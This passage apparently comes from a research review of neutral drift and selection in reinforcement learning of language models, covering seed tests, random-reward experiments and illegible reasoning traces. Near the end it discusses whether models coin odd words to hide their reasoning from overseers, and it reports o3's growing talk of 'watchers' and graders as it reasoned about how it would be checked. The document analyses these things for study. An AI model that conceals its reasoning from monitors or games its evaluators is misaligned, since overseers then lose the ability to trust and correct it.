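The five uncorrelated features are the paper's closest thing to a test of neutral traits. In a version of the experiment that trained all the model's layers, Soubki and colleagues measured the change due to reweighting over the first three updates with fresh rollouts. Three of the five features fell by more than the measurement error in all three runs.

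| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | p-value from the seed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14034 | −0.059 | −0.055 | −0.052 | 0.001 |
| 10288 | −0.048 | −0.041 | −0.042 | 0.002 |
| 1703 | −0.013 | −0.019 | −0.021 | 0.02 |
| 15128 | −0.012 | −0.011 | −0.001 | 0.15 |
| 22996 | −0.140 | −0.009 | −0.042 | 0.25 |

The first two would pass even a threshold of 1%, which allows for testing five features. The changes are small next to those of the strongly correlated features, which moved by up to 0.85, but neutral drift wouldn't move the features in the same direction by such similar amounts in all three runs. They may have changed because the researchers pooled rollouts for different problems when they calculated the initial correlations, so a feature with no overall correlation could still have a nonzero g. They could also have changed because they share weights with something useful that training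 reinforced.

This version also shows why the transmission term matters. Feature 27505 correlated positively with correctness, and reweighting raised its level by about 0.10 in each run. But the model's response to the same text fell by about 0.15, so the level fell overall. Someone who looked only at the level would have wrongly concluded that training selected against the feature.

The equation also becomes hard to estimate when checkpoints are far apart, because a few outputs with a very large ω dominate the average. Between neighbouring updates in the main version of the experiment, 512 rollouts were equivalent to at least 369 equally weighted ones. Across the first three updates in the all-layers version, they were equivalent to between 6 and 12.

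### When a neutral trait is effectively frozen

Equations that leave out sampling noise, such as Rad and colleagues' main one, predict that a trait with a g of zero stays at its starting level. This is a fair approximation for common traits in very large runs. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, one of the largest that an open-weight developer has reported. If a run of that size had 10,000 steps and an η of 0.1, a neutral habit that could appear in any rollout and started at 50% would have a spread of 0.05 logits. The habit would end between 49% and 51% in about two-thirds of such runs.

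In a large run, though, g has to be smaller to count as "near zero." By the earlier crossover formula, with 100 million relevant rollouts in total and a trait at 50%, the effect of a g of only 0.0002 equals that of the noise. Most measurements couldn't distinguish a g of 0.002 from zero, yet it would move the trait from 50% to 62% over those 10,000 steps. So in a large run the frozen approximation fails mainly because few traits are neutral enough.

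It fails for a different reason with narrow traits. If only one rollout in 1,000 could show a habit, the same run has 10 relevant rollouts per step. The spread is then about 1.6 logits if η multiplies the average over those 10 rollouts. Beam's training was also fully asynchronous, meaning generation didn't wait for each update to finish. Some rollouts were therefore probably stale, which can push a trait in one direction even when its g is zero.

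### Finding the cause of a directed push

If a trait changes in the same direction across all the seeds, the change has a systematic cause, but that cause may not be the trait's own effect on reward. The trait may have occurred alongside something useful, shared weights with it, or changed because of ratio clipping. To find the cause, a developer can change one factor at a time, for example by repeating the runs without the upper clipping limit or with random rewards. Random rewards remove any real selective advantage but leave the algorithm's biases in place.

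Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for this problem. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can act on the cause of a misaligned trait. The researchers tested it across several reinforcement learning pipelines. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

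A pressure in this sense is a directed effect, so neutral drift has to be measured separately. An estimate of a pressure from a single run's rollouts is partly due to chance, and may be mostly due to chance if the trait is close to neutral. The spread of estimates across seeds or branches gives the error bar.

### How the seed test misleads

Scorer noise is most harmful at the starting checkpoint. All the runs share that measurement, so an error in it shifts every result in the same direction, and adding seeds doesn't reduce the error. With 1,000 rollouts and a trait at 50%, the error is about 0.06 logits, slightly more than the standard error in the eight-seed example. Scoring the starting model on 100,000 rollouts reduces it to 0.006. Errors at the end of each run are less harmful because they widen the measured spread, which makes the test more conservative.

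Hardware can also add error. Chen and colleagues found that rebuilding one of their lists on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as using a new seed, and they withdrew an apparent effect of training length that was smaller than this difference. For rare traits, the main problem is false positives. If a grader wrongly flags one rollout in 1,000, it will measure a frequency of about 0.1% for a trait whose true frequency is one in a million, and any change in the measured frequency will mostly come from changes in how many rollouts it wrongly flags.

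Testing 100 neutral traits at the 5% level will produce about five false alarms. Dividing the 5% by 100 corrects for this but raises the threshold in the eight-seed example from 0.13 to about 0.34 logits. It is usually better to find candidates in one set of runs and test them in a fresh set.

Choosing the checkpoint after the runs is worse. If an analyst takes the point in each run where the trait was highest, a neutral trait with a final spread of 0.16 logits will appear to rise by about 0.13 logits on average. These peaks also vary less than the final values, so the test would usually indicate selection where there was none.

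The spread measured from a few seeds is unreliable. With three runs, it will be less than half the true spread about 22% of the time. The table's threshold of 0.40 logits allows for this, but applying the usual rule of two standard errors to three runs will misclassify 18% of neutral traits as selected.

The hardest error to notice is a bias shared by all the seeds. If every run sees the same prompts in the same order, chance effects from the choice of prompts will be common to all the runs and will look like selection in the test. In the earlier example with 64 prompts per batch, where the choice of prompts added 16% to the variance, a shared order would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 16%. The seed should therefore change the prompt order as well as the rollouts.

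Even then, the runs share one finite set of prompts. Suppose that in a toy policy like that of Soubki and colleagues, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a random half of the answers have some trait. As training settles on the best answer to each prompt, the trait level will approach its frequency among those 512 best answers, which would typically differ from 50% by about two percentage points. Every seed would move towards that value, so the test would correctly detect selection. But the selection would exist only on those prompts, and a new set could just as easily push the trait the other way.

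## What training on random rewards shows

A developer can remove selection from a run by rewarding each rollout on a coin flip. Right and wrong rollouts then have the same chance of a reward, so every trait has a selective advantage of zero, including correctness and the traits that normally hitchhike on it. Any change that still occurs must come from sampling noise or a bias in the algorithm.

Interest in training on random rewards grew in 2025, when one group found that rewards assigned by coin flip made some language models much better at mathematics. The explanations still conflict, but these experiments are the best evidence so far of how much noise alone can change a model.

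### Why the expected update is zero

In GRPO, any pattern of coin flips in a group is as likely as its mirror image, in which the ones and zeros swap places. The mirror image reverses every advantage and therefore the whole gradient, so the two cancel on average, whatever the rollouts contain. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove this and calculate the noise that remains. For G rollouts of one prompt, the covariance of the gradient is

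Cov = (1 − 2^(1−G)) · F / G

F is the covariance, over single rollouts, of the derivative ∂ ln π(o | q) / ∂w from the REINFORCE formula. The factor in brackets is the chance that a group contains both rewards, which is 0.875 for groups of four and almost 1 for groups of sixteen. For a trait with its own logit, F is p(1 − p), so the variance is the same as in the one-logit formula except for the factor in brackets.

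Coin flips keep the same share of groups mixed at any level of accuracy, so this noise doesn't fade as the model improves.

Mao and colleagues also prove that training on random rewards gives a model no information about which answers are right, so a model that improves can't have learned the answers from its rewards. Replacing the answer key with any other key would leave the distribution of possible runs unchanged, as long as nobody uses the key to choose settings or decide when to stop a run.

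A gradient that averages to zero can still change the average behaviour. The Itô correction was one example. In general, the change depends on the noise and on how sharply the behaviour curves as the weights change, and it can be positive or negative. Adam and ratio clipping also transform the gradient before it reaches the weights, and the transformed gradient may not average to zero even if the original does.

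### Coin flips that raised mathematics scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with no KL penalty. Each step used 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each, split into eight gradient updates. Random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

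Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it already wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift alone would have added about 10 points. Shao and colleagues also gained 15 points without training, by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

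Drift alone probably didn't cause the rise in code. The increase from 65% to 95.6% is 2.5 logits, while the one-logit formula with η = 0.1 gives a spread of only 0.2 logits over 300 of these steps. The effective η may have been larger, which would widen the spread. But accuracy also rose at all four reward probabilities tested, which ranged from 0.1% to 70%, and undirected drift would produce four rises only about one time in 16.

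*Spurious Rewards* proposes that ratio clipping gave the updates a consistent direction, because it favours tokens that are already likely. With clipping on, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose along with the use of code. Disabling clipping in three different ways produced no reliable improvement over 650 steps. Further unclipped runs with other seeds were erratic, with some gaining and others losing, which is the pattern zero-mean noise would produce. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but the abstract of the 2026 conference version presents clipping as the explanation.

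The size of the gain is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu challenged the starting scores in this and similar papers, arguing that training should at least beat what a standard prompt achieves. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper by the chip company's researchers, gives the disputed baseline as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. From the higher baseline, random rewards added about 6 points. That a better prompt can raise the baseline also suggests the model had ability it wasn't using.

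### Rival explanations

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replied that the choice of algorithm was responsible. They trained the same kind of model with two methods that follow the true policy gradient more closely than GRPO does. RLOO is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other rollouts as its baseline, and REBEL approximates the natural gradient. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under both methods, while under GRPO it rose with one seed and fell with another.

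Zero expected gradient implies only that accuracy stays flat on average over seeds. Individual runs could still drift, so the flat runs also show that noise moved accuracy very little at those settings. The two GRPO seeds are harder to interpret because they gave opposite results. A bias towards the model's existing behaviour should usually push both runs the same way, so this looks more like noise, but two runs are too few to be sure. The cleaner evidence for a bias came from a toy problem with two equally good choices, where GRPO drifted towards whichever choice was more likely at the start and REINFORCE did not.

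Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; a different Chen from the sparse-autoencoder comparison) argued in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping was too rare to explain the gains. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least about 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unclipped part averages to zero over many rollouts, while any bias in the correction accumulates. If the whole correction pointed one way, it would exceed the noise after about 17², or 290, rollouts, and a run like Shao's has hundreds of thousands. The experiments are more persuasive, because runs without clipping often improved and runs with clipping sometimes declined. Clipping lowered entropy, as Park and colleagues had found, but accuracy could rise whether entropy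 went up or down.

Chen and colleagues say that random rewards harm strong models less because strong models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Suppose c of the G rollouts in a group are right. Correct rewards would give those rollouts a total push of c(G − c)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. Replacing correct rewards with coin flips reduces that push by c(G − c)/G on average. The average push towards right answers is therefore zero for strong and weak models alike, so the calculation doesn't explain why a strong model would improve on average. It does help explain the size of the fluctuations, which are largest when half the rollouts are right. On harder training problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed what Chen and colleagues describe as a random walk, with little improvement.

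Another possibility is that the models had memorised the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argued for this after testing models with only the start of each problem. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao's results also fit this explanation. On the AIME 2025 competition, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

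Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, copied internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the original and traced the retrieval of stored answers to layers 18 to 20. Scaling certain neurons there strengthened or suppressed the effect. The model also became more confident of the answers to contaminated problems but worse at predicting the text of the questions. Llama and OLMo showed no such split. However, the researchers measured this split in a run that rewarded incorrect answers. That is a form of selection, so the result can't show what neutral noise does.

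Memorisation would explain where the right answers came from, but not why random updates made the model retrieve them. It also doesn't explain the small improvement that Yan and colleagues found on LiveMathBench, a benchmark they treat as uncontaminated. That improvement came from the same subset of questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They suggest that training improved the format of the answers or brought out a latent ability.

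### Two checkpoints, identical rollouts and rewards

The OLMo experiments by Mao and colleagues avoid much of the contamination problem. The developers of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, released checkpoints from throughout its training. Mao and colleagues trained these checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic word problems and tested them on 200 others. The model had been trained on similar problems before, but was unlikely to have memorised these answers.

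The first experiment tested whether a model's own rollouts determine how it responds to noise. It used one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from early in mid-training, a later stage with more mathematics in the data. Each checkpoint generated a set of rollouts, and both checkpoints then trained on each set, with the same coin flips and initial adapter weights. Each combination of checkpoint and rollout set had 16 runs of 500 updates, with four rollouts per update. The updates used no clipping and no penalty for diverging from a reference model.

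| Rollouts from | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Mean change (points) | Highest final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

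Within each source of rollouts, the later checkpoint gained more on average. Chen's explanation can't account for this, because both checkpoints received the same right and wrong answers with the same rewards. With the mid-training rollouts, the difference in mean gain was 10.7 points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 19.0. The tests that Mao and colleagues planned in advance gave less clear results. Only one was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons, and it measured the size of the change in either direction. With the pretraining rollouts, the later checkpoint moved by 13.6 points on average and the earlier one by 1.8.

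In the last row of the table, accuracy improved in 13 of the 16 runs, declined in two and stayed the same in one. If accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. So accuracy tended to rise, even though the expected gradient was zero.

The way the models wrote their answers may explain it. When a model solved the problem and then made up a new one, the main scorer sometimes took the wrong number. Mao and colleagues tried a second scorer that used only the text before the new question. With this scorer, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% and fell to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the source of the rollouts. The mid-training checkpoint started at 14.5% and rose to 38.4% or 39.3%, while the share of its answers with a final-answer marker fell from 93.5% to about half.

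These figures suggest that random updates disrupted each model's usual way of answering. That hurt the pretraining checkpoint, which had often answered correctly, and helped the mid-training checkpoint, which had rarely done so. This explanation is plausible, but Mao and colleagues did not test whether the marker habit itself had lowered the mid-training checkpoint's accuracy.

### Training on random tokens

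The second experiment removed the mathematics from the training prompts. The model, an OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of mid-training, started at 20.5%. Some runs trained on ordinary questions, and others on scrambled or unrelated ones. In two conditions the questions were strings of random tokens, either inside a template with the instruction to solve a mathematics problem or on their own. All the runs used coin-flip rewards, and the test questions were always ordinary arithmetic.

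| Training prompts | Seeds | Mean final accuracy | Median | Highest | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic questions | 32 | 14.0% | 6.8% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| The same questions with words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 14.3% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions in the mathematics template | 16 | 23.3% | 18.5% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens in the mathematics template | 32 | 17.5% | 13.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
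| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 20.5% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

The standard deviation of the final scores was about 16 points with the instruction and 1.7 without it. The runs without the instruction scored between 14.5% and 23% on every intermediate test. Their weights still moved, and by one measure their adapters changed slightly more than those in the runs with the instruction.

This fits the earlier projection formula, in which a trait moves only when the gradient noise lies in directions that affect it. A prompt that asks for a mathematical solution plausibly produces text resembling one, and noise from that text can change how the model answers arithmetic questions. Noise from replies to random strings mostly moves the weights in other directions. The two sets of strings also excluded different tokens, so the comparison isn't perfect.

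Two other models showed a similar contrast in the same test. Qwen2.5-7B started near 44%, and its runs with the instruction ended anywhere from 0% to 91.5%. Without the instruction, all eight runs stayed between 43% and 51%. One Llama-3.1-8B run reached 64% with the instruction, but the model's average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%.

### The average and the best run

In the runs on random tokens with the instruction, mean accuracy fell by 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.9. There is no sign of an average push, but the runs' accuracies spread far apart, as expected from drift. On ordinary questions, the mean fell by 6.6 points, or about two standard errors, so random rewards may have harmed this checkpoint on average. Reporting only that one run reached 78% would suggest that they helped.

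The best run is also bound to look better as the number of seeds grows. For a normally distributed trait, the best of eight runs is typically 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 32 is 2.1. With a standard deviation of 16 points, the best of 32 would be about 33 points above the mean by luck. Picking that run requires the answer key. Mao and colleagues note that choosing one of eight runs can add up to three bits of information about correctness, and for 32 runs the limit is five.

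Scores could rise sharply, but high scores often didn't last. One run on unrelated questions climbed from 18.5% to 86.5% between updates 400 and 500. Another was at 86.0% after 300 updates but finished at 22.5%. In a separate test, rewards were correct for the first 50 updates and random afterwards. One run in that test reached 90.5% by update 100 but ended at 3.0%.

OLMo-2 checkpoints from across its training show the same difference between the average run and the best run. Mao and colleagues ran four seeds with correct rewards and eight with random rewards for each checkpoint in the table below.

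| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Mean change, correct rewards | Mean change, random rewards | Highest final accuracy, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| Early mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |
| End of mid-training | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

They call these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). The first two are well supported for this model and scorer. The third is less stable, because the mean change from random rewards varied between −11.8 and +26.8 points over the 12 mid-training checkpoints and exceeded 10 points at only three. The pretraining checkpoint scored 41.5% under the second scorer, so part of the apparent change between stages may come from how the model presents its answers.

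### Existing ability or new ability

Noise could have improved these scores by teaching a model arithmetic or by making it use arithmetic it had already learned. The jump from 18.5% to 86.5% is strong evidence for the second explanation, because it took only 100 updates on 400 rollouts, with rewards that carried no information about correctness and questions unrelated to arithmetic. Learning to do multi-step sums that way would require many lucky changes that fit together. Changing how the model answers requires far less, and that change can reverse just as quickly.

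The models in the successful runs changed how they answered. In the checkpoint study, 15 runs with random rewards finished at 50% or higher on the main scorer. Under a strict scorer that also required the requested answer line, none of them reached 50%, and eleven scored zero. One model became better at producing right answers but worse at following the format. For example, it correctly worked out a customer's change as $60 but left out the answer-line marker.

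The other explanations fit some of these results, but none explains them all. Clipping can't be necessary, because the runs with shared rollouts didn't use it. In an earlier study of 55 runs by the same group, the probability ratios never left the clipping range. Five of the 30 runs with random rewards still gained more than 10 points. Clipping could still explain why scores rose so consistently in Shao's clipped runs. Memorised answers may account for much of the gain on MATH-500, but they probably don't explain gains on new arithmetic problems. In either case, the model draws on something it learned before the random rewards began.

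Group size offers a more direct test of whether noise matters. Groups of four have about 1.8 times the gradient variance of groups of eight, according to the covariance formula. All five large gains in the 55-run study came from groups of four. But in a preliminary sweep of 1,224 runs, large gains were almost equally common in groups of four (11.4%) and groups of eight (10.9%). The sweep doesn't rule out noise as the cause, because Adam rescales noisy gradients and can cancel most of the difference between group sizes.

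Noise can therefore have a large effect on a model's performance if a small change in habits is enough to bring out an ability the model already has. The same could apply to strategic reasoning that a model had already learned.

### From 500 updates to a long run

These experiments were short and unusually noisy, with only four rollouts per OLMo update. In the one-logit formula, the spread depends on T/N, so a run with 1,024 rollouts per update would need 128,000 updates to spread as far as these did in 500. If Adam cancels the size of the noise completely, the run would need only 500 updates at the same learning rate. Full-model training usually uses a lower rate than Mao's adapters did, which would raise both figures. This range is too wide to forecast a large run from the OLMo results.

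Correctness would also behave differently in an ordinary run, where real rewards select for it. Only incidental traits are free to drift there, and these studies tracked very few of them. Shao and colleagues counted answers that contained Python code, and Mao and colleagues recorded answer markers, but both habits are closely tied to whether a model gets a problem right or the scorer accepts its answer. Neither group reported how often words like "wait" appeared, or whether the tone of the reasoning changed. The longest runs they described lasted about 650 steps, so drift in such habits over many thousands of steps remains unmeasured.

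## Whether strange language in reasoning traces is drift

Odd language in reasoning traces is the best-known candidate for neutral drift in deployed models. Most reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, so it doesn't directly constrain the wording of a trace. Sullivan and Koller reprint part of a GPT-5 trace that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found during an evaluation. It includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by "Now final code steps".

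Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes a similar report from Anthropic. The company's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes illegible reasoning during long rollouts in a few training environments. In a trace that appears to be about solitaire, the model joins its words with hyphens, invents jargon and adds rows of skull emojis. It typically returns to normal language shortly before it calls a tool or answers a person. Jargon at those points could make the tool call fail or confuse the reader, but in the middle of a trace it would do neither. The absence of these problems mid-trace doesn't show whether the strange language arose through random drift or under some pressure.

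### Rival explanations

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) describes six possible causes of odd text. One is natural drift, in which nothing holds a model to human language, so its language changes without getting better or worse. 1a3orn compares this to people isolated on an island for four centuries, whose language would change, but not necessarily in ways that suited the island.

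Another explanation is that the new language is useful. A familiar word takes on a slightly different sense, the new sense helps the model solve tasks, and training reinforces it. In a common version, the text gets shorter so that the model can fit more reasoning into fewer tokens. Belshaw leans towards compression as the explanation for the Claude example.

Training could also reinforce useless text by accident. If a rewarded rollout contains good reasoning followed by a stumble and a repeated word, the reward makes all of it more likely. 1a3orn calls the repeated word a spandrel, the biologists' term for a by-product of evolution, and compares it to an athlete's lucky socks. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) also lists such leftover tokens as a possible cause of illegible reasoning. In the comments on 1a3orn's post, the researcher Bronson Schoen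 quoted a Meta report that gibberish from a coding model usually lowered rewards and became rarer early in training, but could spread later when some rollouts that contained it succeeded.

Some accidental reinforcement is neutral drift. If the repeated word appears in successful rollouts only by luck, its rise is neutral drift, the same mechanism that moved "wait" in the four-rollout example. But if good reasoning regularly produces the repetition, the word is hitchhiking and has a positive selective advantage, so a spandrel can be under selection even if it is useless.

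Finally, a model may return to the language most common in its training data. A model trained mostly on English might reason better in English than in Ukrainian, and a reward for right answers would then favour English traces even for Ukrainian prompts.

1a3orn's other three causes are filler that helps a model leave an unproductive line of thought, conflicts between learned habits, and deliberate concealment. 1a3orn doubts that concealment is a cause, because a model that used strange words to hide its reasoning from overseers should use them more on tests of alignment than on science puzzles. In o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, the word "marinade" was instead 8,344 times as common as in human text on science puzzles and 6,943 times as common on alignment tests.

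The main explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Runs with different seeds | Direction of change | Effect of removing the odd text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral drift | Scatter | None on average | Plain wording would work as well, but deletion can hurt if the words carry meaning |
| Useful or shorter language | May settle on different codes | Towards more reward or fewer tokens | Deletion hurts a lot, and plain wording is worse or longer |
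| Accidental reinforcement | Scatter if the link with success is luck, agree if it recurs | Towards whatever accompanied success | Little or none |
| Return to the dominant language | Agree | Towards the language the model knows best | Forcing the original language hurts, at least at first |

Deleting a strange word from a reasoning trace is a poor test of whether the word arose through neutral drift. Suppose a model has drifted from "graders" to "watchers" by chance. Deleting "watchers" removes part of the reasoning and may lower accuracy, even though the change of word was neutral. Replacing "watchers" with "graders" is a better test because it changes only the wording and keeps the meaning.

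### What the theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller measure how far a model's language is from human language with

LD(π) = average over x of KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, z is the reasoning trace and y is the answer. P is the probability that a person would write a given trace and answer, and π is the probability that the model would. The KL divergence grows when the model assigns very low probability to text that people write, and it becomes infinite if that probability is zero.

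Their first theorem concerns training that rewards only the final answer. For any starting model and any limit on LD, some sequence of checkpoints exceeds the limit while expected reward never falls. To construct one, the proof takes the trace people would be least likely to write for each prompt and follows it with the best answer. Checkpoint n produces this combination with probability at least 1 − 1/(n + 1) and otherwise behaves like the starting model. As n grows, the reward rises and the probability of every other trace falls towards zero.

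Their second theorem shows that LD has a finite upper limit under supervised fine-tuning on examples that include traces as well as answers. The limit depends on the examples and the starting model. It exists because the theorem assumes that training never increases the loss on the examples, and this loss would grow without bound if the probability the model gave to ordinary traces approached zero. The limit may still be high, and Sullivan and Koller note that a particular supervised run could change a model's language more than a reward-trained one.

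Sullivan and Koller stress that outcome rewards allow the language to change but don't make it change. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. The theorems also don't involve batch size or learning rate. The first theorem would hold even with infinitely large batches, which have no sampling noise and so no neutral drift. It shows that the outcome reward doesn't counteract changes in the language, although a KL penalty in the same run could.

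A very high LD doesn't necessarily mean that a trace is hard to read. If people use some word in 1% of traces and a model gradually stops using it but otherwise writes perfect English, the model's LD also has no upper limit, though it rises by only about 0.023 each time the word becomes ten times rarer.

A third theorem shows that any cap on LD also caps the expected reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that developers can't prevent language change without giving up some performance. But LD covers answers as well as traces. People sometimes get a problem wrong, so a model that always got it right would have an infinite LD even if its traces were clear. Sullivan and Koller argue that if people rarely solve a problem, a model that keeps human-like traces must attach right answers to wrong reasoning, which changes what the reasoning means. However, a model could instead learn to write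 the clear, correct traces that people produce only occasionally. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that keeping reasoning readable lowers reward.

### Thirty runs and how well they read one another

Sullivan and Koller then compared the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using base versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model with a variant of GRPO on five seeds and with supervised fine-tuning on five, for 30 runs in total.

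They tested legibility by cutting each trace off at ten points, from the start to 90% of its length. A second model, the reader, saw the partial trace without the question and guessed which answer the model that wrote it would give. The guess counted as correct if it matched that answer, whether or not the answer was right. The readers were three instruction-tuned models in one version of the test, and in another they were the four other models trained by the same method from different random seeds.

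The last two columns of the table give the legibility of the reward-trained runs minus that of the supervised runs, summed over the cut-off points. A negative number means the reward-trained traces were harder to read.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Legibility to outside models | Legibility to other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
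| Llama | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The reward-trained seeds read one another's traces worse than the supervised seeds did for Llama and Gemma, but better for Qwen. In all three cases, the more accurate group was also better at reading its own members' traces, so the result could partly reflect skill at arithmetic. When Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, the differences between seeds became −0.15, −0.14 and +0.39, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

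Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how much each had to learn. Before training, Qwen often answered correctly and then wrote another question, and the scorer took its last answer. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to find new ways to solve the problems, and Sullivan and Koller think the two models' language changed as a side effect. This is plausible, but Qwen is the only one of the three that didn't need new ways to solve the problems, and it also differs from the others in many ways.

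The changes were mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. A reward-trained Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", but correctly gave the price of the grooming as $70. Swapping a trace for one of similar length from another question lowered the probability of the original answer in every run, so the models were using their traces, but this doesn't show whether the odd phrases were useful.

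Neutral drift predicts differences between seeds, but selection can produce them too. A model might have several equally good ways of writing out a calculation, each of which works better once the rest of the model has adapted to it. A run could start using one by chance and selection could then strengthen it, as seems to have happened in the runs that learned to follow wrong suggestions. The seed test could miss this kind of selection too.

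Measuring the distance between seeds throughout training could separate these possibilities. Under neutral drift, the distance should keep growing roughly as the square root of training time. Under selection for different codes, it should grow quickly as each run adopts its code and then level off. Sullivan and Koller compared only one or two checkpoints from each run, which is too few to distinguish these patterns.

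The supervised runs also had an advantage because they all imitated the same example traces. The reward-trained runs had no common text to copy, so their models could be worse at reading one another's traces even if none of them had developed an unusual language.

### Whether the odd text is useful

Jose studied 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, and Alibaba's QwQ, often wrote illegible traces before giving clear answers. Harder questions produced more illegible text. Cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful. But this also shortened the traces, so a fair comparison would remove the same amount of legible text.

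Faulty hosting may have caused much of the illegible text from R1. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) repeated Jose's test on 100 hard science questions, using the same code but a different company to run the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no trace scored above 5. The share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8% overall, and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original traces had been least legible. Both companies appear to have used the same reduced numerical precision, so precision probably doesn't explain the difference.

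Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, but still thought that models get some use out of illegible text, even if clear reasoning would serve them better. In an earlier comment on 1a3orn's post, Jose had favoured a version of accidental reinforcement in which removing the odd tokens would lower performance slightly. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models and notes the limits of using a language model to judge legibility. The 53% figure is therefore weak evidence about what training does to language.

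Compression doesn't explain the most extreme text well. The Claude trace contains a run of four skull emojis, the letter F five times in a row and a long scream, none of which saves tokens. Sullivan and Koller's example traces from reward-trained Llama are often wordier than the supervised ones. Even text that looks abbreviated may not use fewer tokens. A tokeniser can encode "Dog" as one token and "Dg" as two, and in a DeepSeek-V3.2 trace full of such abbreviations, one passage took 92 tokens when full words would have taken 89. Leaving out articles and verbs does save tokens, so a length penalty could explain clipped grammar without explaining repeated nonsense.

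Some odd words seem to carry meaning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's reinforcement learning. All four words became more common and increasingly referred to something outside the task's story, such as a grader or a monitor. Over the same period, the model reasoned more about how its work would be checked, which gave it more occasions to use them. The rise in these words therefore probably isn't neutral drift, though the choice of "watchers" over "monitors" could be, since it has no obvious effect on reward.

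Words such as "disclaim" and "illusions", which o3 sometimes repeats in long loops, have less obvious uses. Traces from before o3's safety training contain far fewer of these loops than traces from the released model. This suggests that many of the loops came from the later training, not from drift over thousands of steps of training on capability tasks.

### A shared direction towards English

The clearest case of directed language change comes from models trained to reason in languages other than English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports GRPO runs on school mathematics problems translated into Chinese, Korean, Ukrainian, Thai and Japanese. The reward counted only correct answers. In seven of the 15 combinations of model and language, the share of words in the prompt's language fell by more than 75 percentage points on the main test, and English replaced it.

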